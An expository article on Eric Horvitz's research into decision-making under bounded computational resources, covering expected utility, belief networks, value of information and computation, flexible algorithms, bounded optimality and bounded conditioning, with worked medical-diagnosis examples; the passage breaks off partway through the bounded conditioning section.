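# Choosing what to compute, observe and ignore: Eric Horvitz's work on decisions under bounded resources

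## Decisions when thinking and observing have a cost

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how to choose among actions when their results are uncertain. Its central rule is to add up the values of each action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and take the action with the highest total. This is quick for a bet on a coin, but a doctor in an intensive-care unit needs time to list the possibilities, collect evidence and do the arithmetic, and the patient may get worse meanwhile. From 1987 the American computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his collaborators extended the theory to such cases. They treated calculating for another minute, running another medical test or showing another line on a screen as an action whose benefit one can estimate in advance and weigh against its cost.

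Horvitz began this work as a doctoral student at Stanford University, in a program that joined medicine and computing. His principal adviser was Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, the practice of applying decision theory to real choices. Horvitz's dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), gathers the early results. Part of the work came from Rockwell International's laboratory in Palo Alto, where his co-author John Breese was a researcher. In 1993 Horvitz moved to Microsoft Research, where most of the later studies of displays, alerts and attention took place. He became Microsoft's chief scientific officer in 2020.

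### States, actions and utilities

A decision model starts from a set of *states*, written H: mutually exclusive ways the world may be, exactly one of which is true. Horvitz also calls them hypotheses. The *actions*, written A, are the options open to the decision maker. Each state has a probability P(H), and each pairing of an action with a state has a *utility* u(A, H), a number for how good the outcome is. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by their probabilities:

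EU(A) = Σ P(H) · u(A, H), summed over all states H.

The probabilities are degrees of belief. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz stress in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991) that a person can use whatever she knows to assign a probability to an event that isn't part of a repeatable series, then revise it as data come in. After many observations, her probability will usually be close to the observed frequency.

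No instrument measures utility, but it can be defined from a person's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions ranks actions by expected utility, whether or not she calculates it. She must be able to rank any two outcomes, her rankings must not run in a circle, and between two gambles on the same pair of outcomes she must prefer the one with the better chance of the better outcome. For any outcome between the best and the worst, there must also be some probability p at which she is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the outcome in between has utility p.

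Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the doctor puts the probability of coronary artery disease at 0.3. She can treat or not treat.

| | Ill (0.3) | Healthy (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

The worst outcome is an untreated illness and the best is a healthy patient left alone. The utility of 0.7 for treating a healthy patient means needless treatment is as bad as a 30 percent risk of the worst outcome. Treating has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76, and not treating has 0.70. She should therefore treat.

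The margin is thin and depends on the 0.3 of utility lost to needless treatment. A missed illness loses 0.9, so the two actions tie when the probability of illness is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. Treating is better above that threshold and worse below it.

### Belief networks and influence diagrams

The example takes the figure of 0.3 as given. In practice a doctor or a program has to work it out from many findings that bear on one another, and a *belief network* is a way of organizing that work. It is a graph whose nodes are uncertain variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. In an example of Horvitz's, arrows run from coronary artery disease and from gastric ulcer to chest pain, because either ailment can cause the pain:

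coronary artery disease → chest pain ← gastric ulcer

Behind each node stands a table. Coronary artery disease may be absent, minor or major, and the table holds a probability for each. Chest pain has four values, from absent to severe and knifelike, and its table needs a separate set of four probabilities for every combination of its causes. If the ulcer is simply present or absent, that makes six sets. The probability of any complete description of the patient is then a product of table entries:

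P(disease, ulcer, pain) = P(disease) · P(ulcer) · P(pain | disease, ulcer).

The vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule uses this product to compute the probability of either ailment once the pain is known: P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E), where E is the evidence.

Missing arrows matter as much as those present. Leaving out an arrow between the ulcer and the artery disease means assuming that, before anyone asks about pain, learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Such assumptions keep large models manageable. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion joint combinations, and without independence each combination would need its own probability. Even so, computing probabilities from the network can be slow. Gregory Cooper proved in 1987 that inference in belief networks is NP-hard, so no method can be fast on every network unless P equals NP, a major open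 question in computer science.

An *influence diagram* is a belief network with nodes added for decisions and for utility. For the patient with chest pain, Horvitz adds a square node for the doctor's decision and a diamond for the value of the outcome. Arrows run into the diamond from the two ailments and from the decision, since the outcome depends on all three. An arrow from chest pain to the decision instead means that the doctor knows about the pain when she chooses. The worked example is this diagram without the ulcer, and its 0.3 is the probability of artery disease once she knows about the pain.

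To represent a test, one adds a node for its result, with an arrow from the disease to the result and another from the result to the treatment decision. Horvitz's larger version also includes an earlier decision, whether to perform an angiogram, an imaging test of the arteries that carries its own risks. The treatment decision is then whether to perform heart surgery, and the better choice may depend on what the image shows.

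### What an observation is worth

With a perfect test, the doctor would treat exactly the patients who are ill. She would get 0.9 three times in ten and 1 seven times in ten, for an expected utility of 0.97, compared with 0.76 without the test. The difference, 0.21, is the value of the test before subtracting its cost. All of it comes from no longer treating healthy patients (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), because she would treat the ill ones even without the test.

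The general formula, for an observation E with possible results e, is

EVI(E) = Σ P(e) · max EU(A | e) − max EU(A) − cost(E),

where EU(A | e) is the expected utility of action A after result e, the sum runs over the results, and each maximum runs over the actions. This is the *expected value of information*. The doctor works it out before she sees any result, by imagining each one, finding the best action under it and averaging. The formula supposes that she acts straight after this one observation, an assumption that decision analysts call *myopic*.

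Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one is positive for 90 percent of ill patients and negative for 80 percent of healthy ones. A positive result then has probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 and raises the probability of illness to 0.27 / 0.41, about 0.66. A negative result has probability 0.59 and lowers it to 0.03 / 0.59, about 0.05. These figures lie on opposite sides of the 0.25 threshold, so the doctor treats after a positive result and not after a negative one. Her expected utility is

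0.27 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.7 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.56 × 1 = 0.901,

and the test is worth 0.141. If its risk and expense come to 0.05 on the same scale, she should order it. At 0.15 she should not.

A poor test might be positive for 60 percent of the ill and half of the healthy. A negative result would then lower the probability of illness from 0.30 to 0.12 / 0.47, or about 0.255. The result is informative, but 0.255 is still above the threshold, so she treats the patient either way and the test is worth nothing. In *Decision Theory Research*, a report on work for the US Department of Defense, Kelly and Peterson (1975) apply this principle to intelligence gathering, stating that information is worth buying only if it changes behavior. In one case, about evacuating personnel from Cyprus if fighting broke out between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, they calculated the value of a perfect forecast and concluded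 that extra intelligence collection should not cost more than $360,000, however good the resulting report. The value of perfect information is often used as a ceiling in this way because calculating it requires no estimate of the real source's accuracy.

The same test applies to the model itself. Henrion and colleagues advise analysts to ask whether adding a detail is likely to change the recommended decision. Relevance alone is not enough reason to add it, since almost everything is relevant to something.

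### Free information, and why real reasoners may refuse it

An observation that costs nothing can never lower an ideal reasoner's expected utility. Let A₀ be the best action without the observation. After any result e, the reasoner can still take A₀, so the best action given e has an expected utility at least as high as that of A₀ given e. Averaging the best action's expected utility over the results, weighted by P(e), gives the expected utility of observing and then choosing. Averaging that of A₀ in the same way gives its expected utility without the observation, because the probabilities after each result average out to the probabilities before it. Observing is therefore at least as good as not observing, and it is strictly better if some possible result would make another action better than A₀.

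Philosophers usually credit this theorem to the British statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but the argument is older. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion plainly false as a general claim and re-examines the proof's assumptions.

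The proof assumes that the observation changes neither the states nor the utilities, but an angiogram can injure the patient, and some patients would rather not know. It also assumes that the reasoner revises her probabilities correctly. A doctor who mistakes the poor test for a good one and withholds treatment after a negative result gets an expected utility of 0.757, slightly less than the 0.76 she would have had by ignoring the test.

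The assumption that mattered most for Horvitz is that thinking takes no time. Suppose the good test is free and harmless, but interpreting it delays treatment, and delay makes treatment less useful to ill patients. Testing first is then worth 0.658 + 0.27x, where x is the utility of late treatment for an ill patient. If x is below about 0.38, the doctor does better to treat at once than to test first.

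A calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, shows how far a real mind is from the ideal one. To check only 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency, a person would have to go through about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, which would take a very fast computer 20 billion years. One response is to keep the ideal as the standard and ask people to approach it, much as physicists begin with a world without friction. Another is to set a standard that takes people's limits into account.

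### Ideas before 1987

In 1955 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, argued that decision theory describes rational action for a mind with unlimited power to compute. He argued that real decision makers *satisfice*, which means they decide what result would be good enough and take an option that reaches it. A satisficing doctor who wanted at least 0.75 would see that treatment offers 0.76 and choose it without working out what the test is worth.

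Most early researchers in artificial intelligence followed Simon and set decision theory aside as too laborious, but in the 1960s and early 1970s several teams built probabilistic programs for diagnosing heart disease or abdominal pain. Within their narrow fields, these programs did about as well as experts. They relied on the crude assumptions that a patient has only one disease and that symptoms are independent of one another once the disease is known. Builders of broader systems devised their own scoring schemes instead. According to Horvitz, later analysis showed that several of these schemes relied on independence assumptions at least as strong as those in the simple probabilistic programs, though less visible.

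Simon defended satisficing on the grounds that human abilities are limited and many problems are forgiving. Horvitz accepted the limits but objected that high-stakes problems are often not forgiving, and that a program that merely does well enough may fall far short of what a little more analysis would achieve. The example supports both views. Stopping at 0.76 gives up 0.141 if the good test is free, but is the right choice if the test costs 0.15. A target of 0.75 leads to stopping in both cases, because it ignores what further effort would gain or cost.

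In 1952 I. J. Good distinguished *type I rationality*, which means following decision theory regardless of the cost of reasoning, from *type II rationality*, which takes that cost into account. In 1977 he sketched how a chess program might apply the idea by estimating how its evaluation of each move would change with more calculation. This is close to what Horvitz later called the *expected value of computation*.

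Howard's information value theory of 1966 showed how to calculate what an observation is worth. He imagined a clairvoyant who can reveal the true value of any uncertain quantity, and asked how much a decision maker should pay to learn it. His example was a company bidding for a contract. In a simple version, the company's own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of about 0.281. If the company knew its own cost before bidding, its expected profit would rise by only 0.010. Knowing the rival bid would add 0.281, doubling the profit, and knowing both would add 0.302, slightly more than the two separate gains combined. The value of several pieces of information together can therefore differ from the sum of their separate values, which is a problem for anyone who chooses tests one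 at a time.

Others soon applied this arithmetic to analysis itself. Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, starts with a rough version of the decision and compares ways of analyzing it further to find the most economical. Matheson treats each calculation as a source of information about uncertain quantities, so the formula for the value of a test applies to it. In 1978, Stephen Watson and Rex Brown also asked how much a decision analysis improves with more work on the model.

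Valuing an analysis in advance was difficult in practice. A test has only a few possible results, but an analysis may produce a whole probability curve, and valuing it beforehand requires a probability for every curve it might produce. Rice (1974), in *The Economics of Decision Making*, a dissertation under Howard, found a way around this for problems in which the loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose the right setting for a decision is an unknown number x, and choosing d instead loses k(d − x)². The best choice is the mean of x, and the expected loss is k times the variance of x. An analysis that will change the mean reduces that loss, on average, by k times the variance of the new mean, as judged before the analysis. The analyst therefore has to guess only how far her best estimate is likely to shift. For other problems, this method gives an approximation.

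Matheson and Rice wrote for human analysts planning a study, whereas Sproull's *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision-Theoretic Methods* (1977) had a computer program, Pegasus, handle the problem. Pegasus planned journeys, such as one from Stanford to the University of Rochester, using a model of the traveler's utilities. It started with rough itineraries and computed an upper limit on how good each could turn out to be. It then worked out the most promising one in more detail, which usually revealed difficulties and lowered its limit. When that plan no longer looked best, Pegasus moved to another.

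Sproull's conclusion applies well beyond travel. When planning uses up resources, a system should maximize the combined utility of planning and carrying out the plan, rather than look for the best plan. He compared the problem to that of a student buying a used car, who reads advertisements, telephones sellers, drives a few cars and perhaps pays for a professional inspection. The plan is trivial, but it is hard to know when to stop each stage and go on to the next. To decide that, a planner needs at least a crude estimate of what its further effort will achieve.

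## 1987: the cost of reasoning enters the decision

Sproull's Pegasus took its own planning effort into account, but it planned only journeys. In July 1987, at a Seattle workshop on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, Horvitz presented a general version of this idea for programs that must act on uncertain beliefs under time pressure. *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* argues that a complete decision analysis is often the wrong goal, and that decision theory can help choose a better one. Horvitz later revised the paper, and some of the ideas people cite it for appear only in the revision.

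### What the axioms leave open

Horvitz divides reasoning under uncertainty into formulating the problem, updating beliefs as evidence arrives, and choosing an action. The axioms of probability and utility constrain only the last two. A doctor who gives artery disease a probability of 0.3 must give its absence 0.7, and given the utilities in the earlier example, she must treat. The axioms don't determine whether her model should include gastric ulcer, separate minor from major disease, or represent a dependence between two symptoms. In practice, engineers asked experts to list whatever seemed relevant.

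When critics complained that probability theory could not express enough, its supporters replied that the theory concerns the consistency of beliefs and preferences, and that formulating the problem is a separate matter. Horvitz accepted this reply, but thought that formulating the problem was the much larger matter.

The axioms also do not specify how to calculate. Exact inference is usually quick in a network where at most one path connects any two variables. Medical networks often have several paths between two variables, for instance when two diseases share two symptoms. Cooper proved that inference in networks of this kind is NP-hard, and the running time of known exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

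Horvitz therefore looked to approximations. He wrote that under enough time pressure, even the strictest formalists become "admirers of heuristics". Approximations have no general guarantee either, since Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the networks' expressive power, which lets them encode hard logic puzzles. But these results concern the worst cases, and *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* points out that they do not invalidate work on solving a particular problem faster. Horvitz's argument doesn't need a guarantee, only that an approximation be worth more, on average, than the complete analysis would be after the delay.

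### The value of a result and the cost of reaching it

Horvitz calls the net expected utility of running a computation its *comprehensive value*, V_c. It has two components. The *object-related value*, V_o, is the expected utility of the best action available once the agent has the result. The *inference-related value*, V_i, is the disutility of the computing itself. This disutility usually comes from delay, but for a doctor it may also come from being unable to follow a program's reasoning. In simple cases, V_c is V_o minus the disutility of computing. Horvitz also allows more complicated combinations, because the harm done by a delay may depend on the patient's condition.

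An agent considering more computation doesn't know what it will produce, so it has to average over the possible results:

ΔV_c = Σ V_c(v′, r′) · p(v′ | r′) − V_c(v, r).

Here v describes the result so far and r describes the resources used to reach it, while v′ and r′ are the same quantities after more computation. Suppose a quick calculation puts the probability of artery disease at 0.30, and ten more minutes of calculation would move it to either 0.40 or 0.20, with equal probability. At 0.40 the doctor would treat, with an expected utility of 0.78. At 0.20 she would not treat, with an expected utility of 0.80. The average is 0.79, which is 0.03 more than the 0.76 from treating at once. If a ten-minute delay reduces expected utility by 0.01, she should let the calculation run, but if it reduces it by 0.05, she should treat at once.

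This is also how one would work out the value of a medical test, although the calculation adds no new fact about the patient. The calculation would be worth nothing to the ideal reasoner of classical decision theory, who immediately sees every consequence of her beliefs.

Horvitz represents the two problems in one influence diagram. The lower part is a diagnosis problem like the earlier one, with a diamond for its utility, V_o. The upper part contains the decisions about how to reason, along with delay, deadline and clarity. It has a second diamond for V_c, which depends on both V_o and these costs. The time a calculation will take is one more uncertain variable, and the agent chooses its reasoning method the same way it chooses a treatment.

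### Computations that can stop early

Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by the time it takes to finish. Horvitz objected that this treats every unfinished result as worthless. One of his counterexamples is a partly sorted file. In later experiments, he plotted each record's key against its position in the file during sorting, so that a completely sorted file appeared as a diagonal line.

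Suppose a hospital wants to sort 1,000 patient records by urgency, and the doctor has time for only the five most urgent patients. Selection sort scans the file for the most urgent record, moves it to the top, and scans the rest for the next. It finds the first patient after 999 comparisons and all five after 4,985. Merge sort sorts each half of the file and then merges the halves. In the worst case, it needs 7,978 comparisons before the final merge begins, and the next five comparisons identify the five patients. Sorting the whole file takes 499,500 comparisons with selection sort and at most 8,977 with merge sort.

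Suppose each of the five patients adds 0.2 to the value of the result, and the delay from every 1,000 comparisons subtracts 0.1. Selection sort takes longer to finish than merge sort, but the best choice is to run it and stop after the fifth patient, when it has done 1 percent of its work and has a comprehensive value of about 0.50. Merge sort has a comprehensive value of about 0.20 when the fifth patient emerges and 0.10 if it runs to the end.

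Horvitz calls computation *flexible* if it responds gracefully to a shortage of resources, and lists four properties it should have. He measures effort as a fraction of the resources a complete solution would need.

*Continuity* means a small change in effort makes only a small change in value. Digital programs move in steps, so Horvitz also counts a program as continuous if each jump in value stays within a limit. The value of selection sort's result rises by 0.2 about every 1,000 comparisons, while merge sort's can go from 0 to 1 within five comparisons. *Monotonicity* means more effort never makes the result worse. Selection sort has this property because it never moves a record out of its final place.

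*Convergence* means that with enough effort the result becomes as good as the complete solution. *Value dominance* means that over some range of effort, the comprehensive value should keep rising even after the cost of the effort is subtracted. For selection sort, measured after each scan, that range ends at the fifth patient. If the cost of 1,000 comparisons were 0.3 instead of 0.1, finding each patient would cost more than it is worth, and there would be no such range.

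Flexible methods are typically slower to reach the complete solution, because making usable partial results takes extra work. A doctor with time for 100 patients should prefer merge sort, which finds them in at most 8,078 comparisons, compared with 94,950 for selection sort.

### Bounded optimality

An agent with several methods must choose one and decide how long to run it. Horvitz's example is a program in an intensive-care unit, where a patient's breathing is getting worse. To decide whether to recommend a costly or dangerous treatment, the program needs the probability of a certain condition. It can calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability and tighten them, or it can estimate the probability by random simulation, which improves faster at first but more slowly later. A physician has specified in advance how quickly delay reduces the value of an answer. Horvitz draws the resulting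 curves without numbers, but they might look like this:

| Minutes of computing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of result, bounds | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Value of result, simulation | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| After a loss of 1% per minute, bounds | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| After a loss of 1% per minute, simulation | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
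| After a loss of 10% per minute, bounds | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0 |
| After a loss of 10% per minute, simulation | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0 |

While the patient is fairly stable and each minute of delay reduces the value of the result by 1 percent, the program should calculate bounds for eight minutes. Another eight minutes would improve the probability estimate, but the delay would make the outcome worse. If the patient's oxygen drops and the loss rises to 10 percent per minute, one minute of simulation is best. If his blood pressure collapses and the loss reaches 40 percent per minute, simulation yields only 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. A stored rule, which can be applied immediately for a value of 0.60, is then better than either calculation.

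The general rule is

S* = argmax over S of [max over r of V_c(S, P, C, r)].

For a problem P in a context C, the agent finds the best amount of resource r for each strategy S, then takes the strategy with the highest comprehensive value. In the workshop text, Horvitz called choosing the best available strategy *bounded optimality*. In the revision, he renamed this *bounded strategic optimality* and used the original term more broadly, to mean making computation as useful as possible under stated assumptions about the problems an agent will meet and the resources it has for reasoning. Russell and Subramanian later quoted and built on this broader definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

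The wider definition allows comparisons between whole agents. An agent's score on each type of problem is the value of its best immediate response plus what its best computation would gain. Its total is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by how often that type of problem occurs. Suppose agent A scores 0.80 on routine cases and 0.20 on emergencies, while agent B, with better stored responses but weaker analysis, scores 0.75 and 0.80. If 10 of 100 cases are emergencies, B leads by 75.5 to 74, but if only five are, A leads by 77 to 75.25.

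This calculation assumes that problems are independent and that their mix doesn't depend on the agent's abilities. Horvitz adds that a full comparison should also count the costs of building and maintaining the hardware and of acquiring the knowledge. His later summary, *Bounded optimality*, adds that a designer must also specify which features of the machine she can change and which are fixed, because different constraints define different classes of bounded optimality.

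In the revised paper he named several difficulties with the concept. An agent that examines its own beliefs to decide how to reason may change them in the process, a problem he compared to measurement in quantum physics. A little more thought about how to reason might also reverse the agent's choice of method, at any level of reflection. In an emergency, the time spent checking that a method is optimal reduces the value of the answer, so designers will generally have to do part of the analysis beforehand. Proving true optimality requires showing that no possible method could do better with the same resources. Without such a proof, one can only compare agents that use a given set of methods.

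### Six ways to simplify

The first promising method on Horvitz's list is to compute bounds on a probability instead of its exact value. If the treatment threshold is 0.25, a doctor who knows only that the probability of illness lies between 0.28 and 0.60 can stop calculating and treat, because the whole range is above the threshold. She can't do so if the range is 0.10 to 0.60, because the probability may be below the threshold. Cooper had used a search procedure that works first on the parts of a problem most likely to tighten the bounds.

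*Simulation* generates random cases from the network and counts how often the condition occurs. In the simplest form, if the true probability is 0.30, the typical error is about 0.046 with 100 cases and 0.015 with 1,000. With only 100 cases, the estimate could easily fall below 0.25. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many cases. Horvitz cites work that found the simulation methods of the time intolerably slow on many realistic networks.

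The next method, *completeness modulation*, leaves out some of the dependencies. Experts rank them by importance, and the program includes as many as time allows. Horvitz and his colleagues collected such rankings from medical experts. In the extreme case, the program treats all findings as independent given the disease, which can count the same evidence twice. Suppose two findings always occur together, and each is three times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones. From a starting probability of 0.30, treating them as independent gives 0.79 instead of the correct 0.56, and the doctor treats the patient either way. From 0.04, it gives 0.27 instead of 0.11, and she treats a patient she should not treat. The early diagnostic programs had relied on this assumption, but according to Horvitz, nobody had determined how much it worsened results in many real problems.

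*Abstraction modulation* uses a coarser model and solves it exactly. The chest-pain network needs six sets of probabilities for four kinds of pain. If the model records only whether each disease is present and whether the patient has pain, it needs four sets, each covering pain and no pain. A system might store several networks at different levels of detail and use coarser ones as time runs short.

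*Local reformulation* changes only a troublesome part of the network. For example, a symptom with ten possible yes-or-no causes requires a table with 1,024 rows. A *noisy-OR* replaces the table with ten numbers, each giving the chance that one cause produces the symptom by itself. It assumes that the causes act independently. If artery disease causes pain with probability 0.8 and an ulcer with probability 0.5, a patient with both has pain with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* describes a later method that predicts which regions of a network will slow down the calculation and breaks them up.

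The last method is to use *stored defaults*, such as the rule for the patient whose blood pressure collapses. A machine can prepare these defaults while idle, starting with problems that are likely, important or urgent.

### Answers worked out in advance

In *The Compilation of Decision Models*, presented in 1989, Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz worked out when storing answers is better than calculating them. Robotics researchers had begun to build machines that react by stored rules, but had chosen the rules informally.

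Their model has one yes-or-no hypothesis, one action to take or omit, and findings that are independent given the hypothesis. Each finding has a *weight of evidence*, the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it is if the hypothesis is true. Weights simply add up. The agent acts if their sum exceeds

W* = ln(p* / (1 − p*)) − ln(P(H) / (1 − P(H))),

where p* is the threshold probability for acting. For the patient with chest pain, p* is 0.25 and P(H) is 0.30, so W* is about −0.25. A negative result on the good test from the earlier example has a weight of ln(0.1 / 0.8), or −2.08, and the doctor withholds treatment. A negative result on the poor test has a weight of ln(0.4 / 0.5), or −0.22, which is just too weak to change her decision.

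A program that calculates adds up the weights of all m findings when a case arrives. One that relies on stored answers uses only n of them and looks up the action in a table with an entry for every combination. The table has 2ⁿ entries: 1,024 for ten findings and more than a million for twenty. Heckerman and colleagues compare the designs by their value over the life of the system:

net value = r · (expected utility per case − cost of processing time) − cost of memory,

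where r converts the value of one case into the value of all the cases the system will handle. To choose the findings, they add whichever one raises the net value most, assuming each time that it will be the last, and stop when none raises it. They then compare the result with the program that calculates. The procedure is myopic and can miss findings that are valuable only together, so they suggest looking a few steps further ahead.

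A tree can take less memory than a table. In one example, the agent acts at once if finding 7 is present. If it is absent, the agent checks finding 3. If finding 3 is also absent, the agent does nothing, and if it is present, the choice depends on finding 6. This tree has seven nodes, while a full table for three findings has eight entries. The saving is small here, but it can be large when one early finding is enough to determine the action in many cases. *Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams* develops the idea for human teams, who need rules that are simple to follow when time is short.

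To estimate the loss from ignoring findings, Heckerman and colleagues used the fact that the sum of many independent weights approximately follows a bell curve. They could then calculate the chance that the sum falls on the wrong side of W* as an area under the curve, without listing every combination of findings. They applied this method to three invented patterns of evidence. Where several findings were strong, storing about 16 findings lost less than 1 percent of the expected utility, and the table takes 8 kilobytes at one bit per entry. Where most findings were weak, keeping the loss below 1 percent required about 50 findings, and the table would take some 140 terabytes.

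Storing answers is therefore worthwhile when a few findings provide most of the evidence. Heckerman and colleagues left open how often this happens in real domains, but planned to examine data on it. Calculation is also unusually fast in their model because it needs only a few additions. More complex models would take longer to calculate, but would often also need more memory for stored answers.

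### Is the analysis itself too costly?

In the revised paper, Horvitz says that satisficing may give up much utility when the stakes are high, but he doesn't measure the loss. Simon (1978) had already answered this objection in his Nobel lecture. He argued that weighing the costs and returns of further search requires estimates that the decision maker can't make, in a situation already too complex for her. Instead, he said, she can satisfice and raise or lower her aspiration level with experience.

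In 1956, Simon analyzed the example of selling a house. Suppose offers are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and waiting for each one costs 0.02. The best policy is to accept the first offer above 0.8, which yields 0.80 on average after costs. A seller who accepts anything above 0.5 gets 0.71, and one who holds out for 0.95 gets only 0.575. A badly chosen acceptance level can therefore be expensive, as Horvitz warned. But if working out the best level costs 0.10, a seller with a level of 0.5 does better to keep it, because switching would gain her only 0.09. She may also find a good level by trial and error. Simon thought that in the long run adjustable levels might lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs included.

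Simon's and Horvitz's positions overlap more than the charge suggests. Simon used "satisficing" both for finding the best solution for a simplified world and for finding a good enough solution for a more realistic one, and he held that neither approach is better in general. He had used the first himself to plan factory production. He assumed that all costs rise with the square of a quantity, which makes the best rule easy to compute and dependent only on expected sales. Horvitz's coarser models and omitted dependencies are simplifications of the same kind. He adds a way to choose among them by estimating the benefits and drawbacks of each.

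Whether that choice is worth making depends largely on how often its results are used. A seller with one house should not spend 0.10 on an analysis that gains 0.09, but for a firm that sells 100 houses under the same conditions, the analysis costs only 0.001 per house. Horvitz's intensive-care program is like the firm, because the physician assesses the loss from delay once and the program uses that assessment for many patients. Simon's objection is stronger for a new problem that occurs only once, because the agent has to estimate the value of further thought while already losing something to the delay.

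## 1988 to 1990: when to stop computing and act

In an emergency, a program has to estimate the value of further computation quickly. Between 1988 and 1990, Horvitz derived formulas for this value and built Protos, a program that re-evaluates one of them as it works on a medical decision and stops when more calculation is no longer worth the delay. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman presented part of this work in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), and Horvitz's dissertation gives the full account.

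### The expected value of computation

The *expected value of computation* (EVC) is Horvitz's later name for ΔV_c, the net gain from more computation in his 1987 paper. When delay is the only cost, it is

EVC(S, t) = Σ p(π′ | S, t) · u(π′) − u(π) − cost(t).

Here π is the result so far, and u(π) is the utility of acting on it immediately. The sum runs over the results π′ that method S might produce if it runs for a further time t.

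How long an agent should compute before acting depends on how delay does harm. Suppose the agent has two methods. The flexible method always has a partial result ready, worth 1 − e^(−0.1t) after t seconds, which is 0.63 after 10 seconds and 0.86 after 20. The all-or-nothing method produces nothing for 20 seconds and then a perfect result worth 1.

If each second of delay costs a fixed amount c, the agent should run the flexible method until another second improves the result by no more than c. For a result worth 1 − e^(−kt), the rate of improvement is k · e^(−kt), and setting it equal to c gives the stopping time

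t* = ln(k / c) / k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the agent stops after 23 seconds. The result is then worth 0.90, and the delay subtracts 0.23, leaving a net value of 0.67. If c doubles to 0.02, the agent stops after 16 seconds with a net value of 0.48. If c is 0.1 or more, it should act without calculating.

The choice is simpler when the deadline is known. Waiting does no harm before the deadline, so the agent picks the method with the best expected result at that moment and runs it until then. If the deadline is uncertain, the agent averages each method's value over the times when the deadline might fall.

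| | Flexible method | All-or-nothing method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.01 per second | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deadline at 15 seconds | 0.78 | 0 |
| Deadline at 30 seconds | 0.95 | 1 |
| Deadline equally likely at any time up to 40 seconds | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The all-or-nothing method is better when the agent is sure to have 20 seconds, and much worse when it isn't. If the method also gave a partial result worth 0.6 after ten seconds, its expected value under the uncertain deadline would rise by 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, because the deadline has a one-in-four chance of falling between ten and 20 seconds. Horvitz proves that an extra intermediate result always raises a method's expected value under an uncertain deadline if nothing else about the method changes. Usually, though, producing the extra result also slows the method down.

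An agent can also face a steady loss and an uncertain deadline together. If it uses a flexible method, the possible deadline doesn't change when it should plan to stop, because it can use its current result whenever the deadline comes. But the deadline can change which method is better. With a loss of 0.01 per second and the same uncertain deadline, the flexible method is worth 0.57 and the all-or-nothing method 0.35. Without the deadline, the all-or-nothing method is worth more.

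These calculations assume that the agent knows in advance how its results will improve. A real program can usually predict this only roughly, and it gets more information as it runs. Horvitz therefore recommends a myopic rule for most purposes. The program estimates the EVC of one more small step, takes the step if the EVC is positive, and estimates again using the new result.

### Bounded conditioning

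To apply this rule to medical diagnosis, Horvitz needed a flexible way to calculate probabilities in a belief network. He developed one with Jaap Suermondt and Gregory Cooper, starting from an exact method that Judea Pearl had published in 1986.

Pearl's method picks a few variables and fixes their values to break every loop in the network, leaving at most one path between any two variables. It solves the loop-free network, which is quick, once for each combination of those values. Each combination is a subproblem, and its *weight* is the probability of those values given the evidence. The exact answer is the weighted average of the subproblems' answers. The number of subproblems doubles with each yes-or-no variable picked, from 32 for five variables to 32,768 for 15, so an exact answer may come too late.

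*Bounded conditioning* solves the subproblems in order of weight and keeps track of what the rest could still contribute. In an unsolved subproblem, the probability of illness can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. After any number of steps, therefore,

lower bound = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ, summed over the solved subproblems,

upper bound = lower bound + total weight of the unsolved subproblems,

where wᵢ is a subproblem's weight and pᵢ is the probability of illness within it. Suppose two yes-or-no variables break all the loops, which gives four subproblems:

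| Subproblem | Weight | Probability of illness | Lower bound after solving | Upper bound after solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.112 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.232 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.316 | 0.376 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.370 | 0.370 |

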